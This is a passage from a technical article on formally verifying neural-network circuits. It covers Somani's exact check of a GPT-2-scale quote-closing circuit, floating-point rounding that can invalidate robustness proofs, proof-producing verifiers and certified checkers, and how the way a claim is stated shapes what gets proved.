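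1. The program reads the tokens and selects the position of the double quote. Since the prompt is fixed, so is the selection, and attention needs no variables.
2. The embedding at that position is $(1/2, -1/4)$. One neuron in MLP 0 has weights 2 and 1, and the other has weights 1 and 4. Their weighted sums are $3/4$ and $-1/2$.
3. The signs of these sums determine which half of LeakyReLU applies to each. With $\alpha = 1/10$, the neurons output $3/4$ and $-1/20$.
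4. If the program head doubles both numbers, the final residual is $(3/2, -1/10)$.
5. If the first entry is the double quote's score and the second is the single quote's, the double quote wins by $8/5$. This agrees with the reference program.

For robustness, the verifier leaves the disturbance $\eta$ at the final residual as an unknown. The gap becomes

$$\frac{8}{5} + \eta_1 - \eta_2,$$

and the formula for the certified radius gives $(8/5)/2 = 4/5$.

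The real vectors have 768 entries, and MLP 0 in a standard GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. The solver might have to consider two cases for each neuron if the prompt were unknown, but with a known prompt, each sign takes one calculation. Somani does these calculations with exact fractions, so rounding can't produce the wrong sign.

### Four claims in 67 seconds

The declared domain contains 1,280 different prompts. A fixed procedure generated them without using the model's outputs, and Somani recorded a hash of the list so that later changes would be detectable.

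| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | Compare each decision with the reference program | 1,280 of 1,280 agree |
| Invariance | Compare the decisions on related prompts | 1,280 of 1,280 pass |
| Edge necessity | Fold again with each edge deleted | 640 witnesses for each of the three edges |
| Robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Divide the margin by the L1 norm | All prompts pass, with a minimum radius of 0.01515 |

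The whole check took 66.61 seconds. About 16 seconds of that went to a one-time calculation, presumably combining weights that are the same for every prompt. The 1,280 folds took about 51 seconds, or 40 milliseconds each. The final comparisons took no measurable solver time.

Building the formulas for one input with Somani's older full encoding took about 494 seconds, roughly 12,500 times as long as a fold. He compared the two methods on eight prompts and got identical results, which is a useful but small test of the folding code.

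Neither of the claims that the May version assigned to a solver needed one here. The edge witnesses came from 5,120 evaluations of the complete circuit and the three ablated ones, and the margin formula established robustness. Somani describes the problem as "simplified" to "exact arithmetic without search".

This simplification depends on where the disturbance enters. A disturbance at the embedding could change the signs of the neurons' sums in MLP 0. In the example, moving each entry of the embedding by up to 0.01 changes the second neuron's sum of $-1/2$ by at most 0.05, so the sum stays negative and the circuit remains linear over the whole range. If the sum had been −0.02, both signs would be possible. With many such neurons, a solver or bound-propagation verifier might have to search through combinations of signs.

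The robustness margin is fairly small. Because the radius is exact, the claim would fail at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ for at least one prompt. The constant standard deviation near the model's output is 0.303, so a disturbance of 0.01 is about 3% of the usual spread there. The circuit's final residual may be on a different scale, since most of the model is switched off.

The 1,280 prompts are also less varied as tests of the circuit than they may seem. If the program selects only the opening quote, the scores depend only on which token it is and where it appears. Two prompts that match in both get exactly the same scores, whatever their other words. Most of the variety therefore tests whether the program finds the right position.

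Somani limits his claim to the listed prompts, but that structure might make it possible to prove a much broader claim. One could first prove that the program finds the opening quote in some large class of texts, then fold the circuit for every combination of quote token and position. Two quote tokens and 1,024 positions would require 2,048 folds, which would take about 80 seconds at the same speed.

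### Why every edge has 640 witnesses

Somani reports that each edge matters for one whole class of inputs. This is probably because the circuit is a single chain, so deleting any edge makes it give the same answer to every prompt. If half of the 1,280 prompts need a double quote and half need a single quote, that answer is wrong for 640 of them.

This is least obvious for the edge from the embedding to MLP 0. Without that edge, the program still selects the opening quote, but MLP 0 outputs the same vector at every position, so what the head reads there is the same for a double quote as for a single one.

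The number of witnesses therefore depends on how many prompts need each type of quote and can't be used to rank the edges by importance. If 900 prompts needed a double quote and 380 a single quote, each edge would have either 900 or 380 witnesses, depending on the constant answer.

### A second route through the model

Each edge is necessary when the rest of the model is switched off, but the program heads are barely necessary in the full model. When Somani removed both, 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions (about 98%) stayed the same. The frozen part of the model must therefore contain another route for closing quotes. Training the program heads can't have created that route, because the rest of the model was frozen.

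Deleting the program head's output changes 640 decisions in the isolated circuit, while deleting both program heads changes only 24 in the full model. By contrast, performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues deleted a circuit's nodes from their network. Somani's circuit can close quotes by itself, but understanding how the full model usually closes them would require studying the other route too.

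The training Somani used in the small models can move a mechanism out of such routes, but it changes other weights, so the guarantee that comes from freezing them no longer holds. He suggests looking for a method that moves a behaviour into the program while keeping a similar guarantee.

### What Somani does not claim

Somani used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, train the program heads, extract the final circuit and verify it. If the heads have GPT-2's usual dimensions, each has about 98,000 trainable weights, which gives it ample capacity to fit a particular list of prompts. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the circuit performs on other prompts, and Somani makes no claim about them. He also records a counterexample that a solver found outside the domain.

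He doesn't claim that the circuit predicts the right token from the full vocabulary, or that no smaller circuit exists. For example, the program head might be able to read the quote type directly from the embedding, which would give a circuit with two edges.

The result applies to a modified model, not to GPT-2 as originally trained. Other researchers have proved narrower properties of the original. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-2 Small's softmax and LayerNorm and checked whether a head still attends most to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. They tested two first-layer heads that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated tokens. For changes to the embeddings of up to 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt. These proofs cover where a head attends, not which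 token the model predicts.

Somani's revision is a single-author preprint, drafted with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. No later version or independent check seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Somani has released the code, the verification record for each prompt, and a hash that identifies the exact model. The full check took him about a minute, so repeating it should take little computing time.

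## What a verdict relies on

Enumeration and SMT solving check slightly different things. Enumeration runs the circuit's own code, so its verdict is about the numbers a particular computer produces, including rounding. A solver works on an exported copy of the circuit in exact arithmetic, so its verdict applies to the running network only if the copy matches the network closely enough. The same condition applies to Somani's GPT-2-scale check, which needed no solver search but still used exact fractions.

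### Rounding in the code that runs

Neural networks often run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer rounds the result of every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. Just above $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$. As a result, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first.

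The order of additions can vary with the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a digit classifier with neurons that detect this order and make the network answer wrongly under some orders. In PyTorch on a GPU, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time, so running the whole test set in batches of ten would not have revealed the failure.

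They designed that network to fail. In an ordinary circuit, rounding should change a decision only when two scores are nearly equal, but it can still make a comparison of scores misleading. When Somani merged the fixed normalisation constants into the neighbouring weights, the merged model was algebraically identical to the original, but at first it seemed to differ noticeably because of a 16-bit number format. After he did the merge in 64 bits and the comparison in 32, no score differed by more than 0.000066.

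An enumeration verdict therefore applies only to the code, number format, hardware, batch size and tie-breaking rule used to produce it. The list of inputs also has to be complete and free of duplicates, unlike the one in Somani's pilot experiment.

### From exact scores to computed ones

The weights can be exported exactly, because every finite 32-bit floating-point number is a fraction. For example, 0.1 is stored as exactly $13421773/2^{27}$. If the export is correct, the copy differs from the running network only because the network rounds its intermediate results.

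If rounding changes each candidate's score by at most $E$, the winner's lead can shrink by at most $2E$, as with a pruned network and its original. If the exact margin is more than $2E$, the running network makes the same decision as the exported copy. A proof that uses this argument must also show that rounding changes each score by at most $E$.

For a single layer there is a standard bound. If a score is a sum of $n$ products $w_i r_i$, then

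$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \le \big((1+u)^n - 1\big)\sum_i |w_i r_i|,$$

where $u = 2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. This leaves out a tiny term for results very close to zero and assumes that no number becomes too large to store. With 768 products, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.000046. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10, each score is within 0.00046 of its exact value, and any margin above 0.00092 is safe. The bound holds for every order of addition, so it still applies if a different batch size merely reorders the sum.

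Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends this to a whole network by following the error from layer to layer. Let $D_\ell$ be a limit on the distance between the computed and exact vectors after layer $\ell$. Then

$$D_\ell = s_\ell D_{\ell-1} + e_\ell,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the most that the layer can stretch an incoming error and $e_\ell$ is the most that its own rounding can add. If the incoming error is at most 0.000002, and the layer can triple it and add 0.000001, the outgoing error is at most 0.000007. The method also checks each layer for overflow.

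Somani instead measured the error. At GPT-2 scale, the exact copy's candidate scores differed from PyTorch's by at most $1.11 \times 10^{-8}$. The smallest certified radius was 0.01515. Even if the two tokens' output vectors were only 1 apart in L1 norm, the smallest margin would be about 680,000 times $2E$, so rounding almost certainly didn't change any of the decisions he compared.

But Somani rightly lists this error as measured, not verified. His measurements cover only the runs he made, and a different processor could round differently. The robustness claim also covers a continuum of disturbed residuals, so nobody can measure the error on all of them. A proof could use the certified radius, because rounding in earlier layers moves the final residual only a little. The proof would have to bound that movement and the rounding in the last layer, then show that the margin is large enough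 for both.

Measurements can form part of a proof. Murray runs the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision and measures how far apart the results are at some layer. If they differ by 0.000003, and the 64-bit result is provably within $10^{-12}$ of the exact one, then the 32-bit result is off by at most $0.000003 + 10^{-12}$. This bound is proved for that input and that run.

### How exact proofs have failed in practice

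Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases where rounding invalidates a robustness proof. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that can in principle decide every robustness claim about a ReLU network. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the certified range for an image that PyTorch classified differently.

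They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of the same network, 320 cases in all. The search succeeded in 82 of them, 32 of which involved a faster but less accurate method of computing convolutions. This is a high failure rate, but they had chosen images almost exactly on the edge of what MIPVerify would certify.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger disturbance than the one needed does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because the weights of some networks can make those errors much larger.

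Murray's experiments test a certifier that calculates how fast the score gap can change as the input moves and checks that the margin is large enough. Its calculation is exact and formally verified, and it usually overestimates the danger, which might leave enough room for rounding. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual disturbance sizes. Murray did find false certificates for specially chosen images, but only with disturbances of about 0.000002 or less.

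Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect at the output. Near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because the running network classified a nearby image differently. In a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

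Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on networks with hidden triggers. Every configuration missed a trigger that depended on whether the network ran in 32 or 64 bits, and another that depended on the order of additions. The order trigger did not activate in any of the setups they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it, because the possible orders on a real system are hard to list.

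Rounding is still unlikely to be a problem for a researcher checking a circuit in their own model, provided the margins are comfortable. It matters more when somebody else supplied the weights. It also weakens the guarantees on Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits because, according to Murray, α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

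Murray's certifier includes rounding in its test. It certifies an input $x$ only if

$$\text{computed margin at } x > L\varepsilon + E_x + E_{\text{near}},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the exact margin can change, $E_x$ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at $x$, and $E_{\text{near}}$ does the same for every input within $\varepsilon$. Both rounding terms are necessary because the argument goes from the computed margin at $x$ to the exact one, across to a nearby input, and back to the computed margin there.

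The drop in certified accuracy depends heavily on the network. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that were both classified correctly and certified, fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on handwritten digits and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Using 64-bit measurements raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The certifier issues no certificates for the altered networks, which is the safe answer.

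GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on the same CIFAR-10 network, even in a version that somewhat undercounts the rounding. In 64 bits, neither tool lost any certificates. If 64-bit behaviour is what matters, running a small circuit in 64 bits may therefore be the easiest solution.

One can also verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for a benchmark of networks written in C, because ONNX, the usual exchange format, doesn't fully specify the order and precision of operations. Murray reports that these networks have at most 170,000 parameters and that existing tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

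Jia and Rinard suggest removing the errors instead. If every exact output is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed output is never off by more than 0.004, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. This requires training a network with suitably coarse weights and activations. According to *TAO* (2025), other systems fix the order of operations so that every run gives identical results, which makes them somewhat slower and takes some extra engineering work.

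### A counterexample takes one run to check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the circuit on it, so, as with an edge witness, nobody has to trust the solver. But the run can be inconclusive when two scores are almost equal, because a disagreement with a gap of $10^{-9}$ might exist in exact arithmetic and disappear in PyTorch. The organisers of the neural network verification competition faced this issue when tools disagreed. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's constraints very slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another earned points for refuting it.

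*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organisers tightened the rule for counterexamples in 2026. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software version. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases independently of the implementation. Reporting the score gap along with any witness for a circuit would help.

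An "unsatisfiable" verdict provides no input to run through the network, so it relies on the whole solver, which is a large program optimised for speed. Cebeci and colleagues note that solver bugs can cause wrong answers as well as timeouts. Proving the solver correct is rarely an option, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as close to infeasible for a mature neural network verifier.

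### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can instead produce a record of why no solution exists, which a much simpler program then checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for neural network verifiers that use simplex and split ReLUs into cases, and implemented it in Marabou, an SMT-based verifier.

One of their examples is the network

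$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

with $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The query asks for an output between 0.25 and 0.5. None exists, because $y$ is always 0. The proof is a tree whose branches are the two states of each ReLU, and each branch ends in a contradiction.

| Case | Required | But the bounds give |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$ |
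| First active, second inactive | $y \ge 0.25$ | $y = 0$ |
| Both active | $-2x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 0$ | $-2x_1 + 2x_2 \le -2$ |

In a real network, a contradiction may involve thousands of equations. The proof therefore gives a multiplier for each equation, and the checker multiplies the equations and adds them up. For the last row, write $b_1$ and $f_1$ for the input and output of the first ReLU and $b_2$ for the input of the second. The equations are $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$, $f_1 = b_1$ and $b_2 = -2f_1$. With multipliers −2, −2 and 1, they add up to

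$$b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2.$$

The right side is at most $-2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = -2$, but an active ReLU needs $b_2 \ge 0$. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. However the solver found the multipliers, the checker only has to do the sums and confirm that the tree covers both states of every ReLU it splits.

Verifiers also narrow the range of a variable during the search, and the proof must include a similar justification for each of these steps. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query again.

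The proofs can be very large because every split adds a branch. For the property that took Reluplex about 1.5 million splits, a proof would contain about 1.5 million contradictions, each with its own multipliers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a complete proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about shrinking these proofs.

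Trust in the verdict then depends on the checker. Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a checker should ideally come with its own proof of correctness. Researchers have since built one that does, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes as the first certified checker for neural network verification. Other kinds of solver still need a similar checker.

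Even a perfect checker confirms only that the formulas have no solution. If the export swapped two weights, the proof would be valid but about the wrong network. Isac and colleagues' method covers only piecewise-linear functions, so it wouldn't handle the products in ordinary attention. Somani's folded circuit avoids both the products and the search, so a second program could check the result for that circuit by repeating the calculation.

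### Choices that no method checks

Even a completely reliable verdict depends on how the researcher stated the claim. For example, a toy quote circuit might score the double quote 0.4 higher than the single quote on every text that opens with a double quote, and 0.4 lower on every text that opens with a single quote. Every text in the declared domain contains one quote mark, and the reference program closes the unmatched quote. Everything outside the circuit is zero. Disturbances of up to 0.01 enter at the final residual, where they can change the gap between the two scores by at most 0.02.

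The circuit passes equivalence and robustness. Each row of the table changes one choice and leaves the circuit alone.

| Choice | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Add `print("it's`, where the circuit reads the apostrophe as the last quote mark | It chooses a single quote, so equivalence fails |
| Candidate tokens | Add a comma, which scores 0.9 when the quotes score 0.7 and 0.3 | It chooses the comma, so equivalence fails |
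| Ablation rule | Use averages outside the circuit, which add 0.5 to every gap | Single-quote texts get a gap of +0.1, so equivalence fails |
| Perturbation site | Disturb the embedding, where a change of 0.01 can move the gap by 0.6 | The decision can flip, so robustness fails |
| Reference program | Close the kind of quote that appeared last | Equivalence still holds on the original domain |

The last row shows a different sort of problem. The two programs agree on every text with one quote mark, so the proof supports both equally. When the text with the apostrophe is added, the programs give different answers on it. The circuit matches only the second program there, so whether it passes depends on which program the researcher wrote down.

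Neither enumeration nor a solver can determine which version of the claim is the right one, but a precise record lets other people see which version was proved. According to Ladner and colleagues, a new version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for stating problems, allows a claim to refer to several networks. Researchers could therefore use a standard file to state that a circuit agrees with the full model on an exact set of inputs.

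Somani saw how much a single prompt can matter while still trying to extract a sparse circuit from the GPT-2-sized model. He used 768 prompts to choose a 17-edge quote circuit, then tested it on 512 new ones, and it got 511 right. If the declared domain had been just those 511 prompts, the circuit would have passed the equivalence check.
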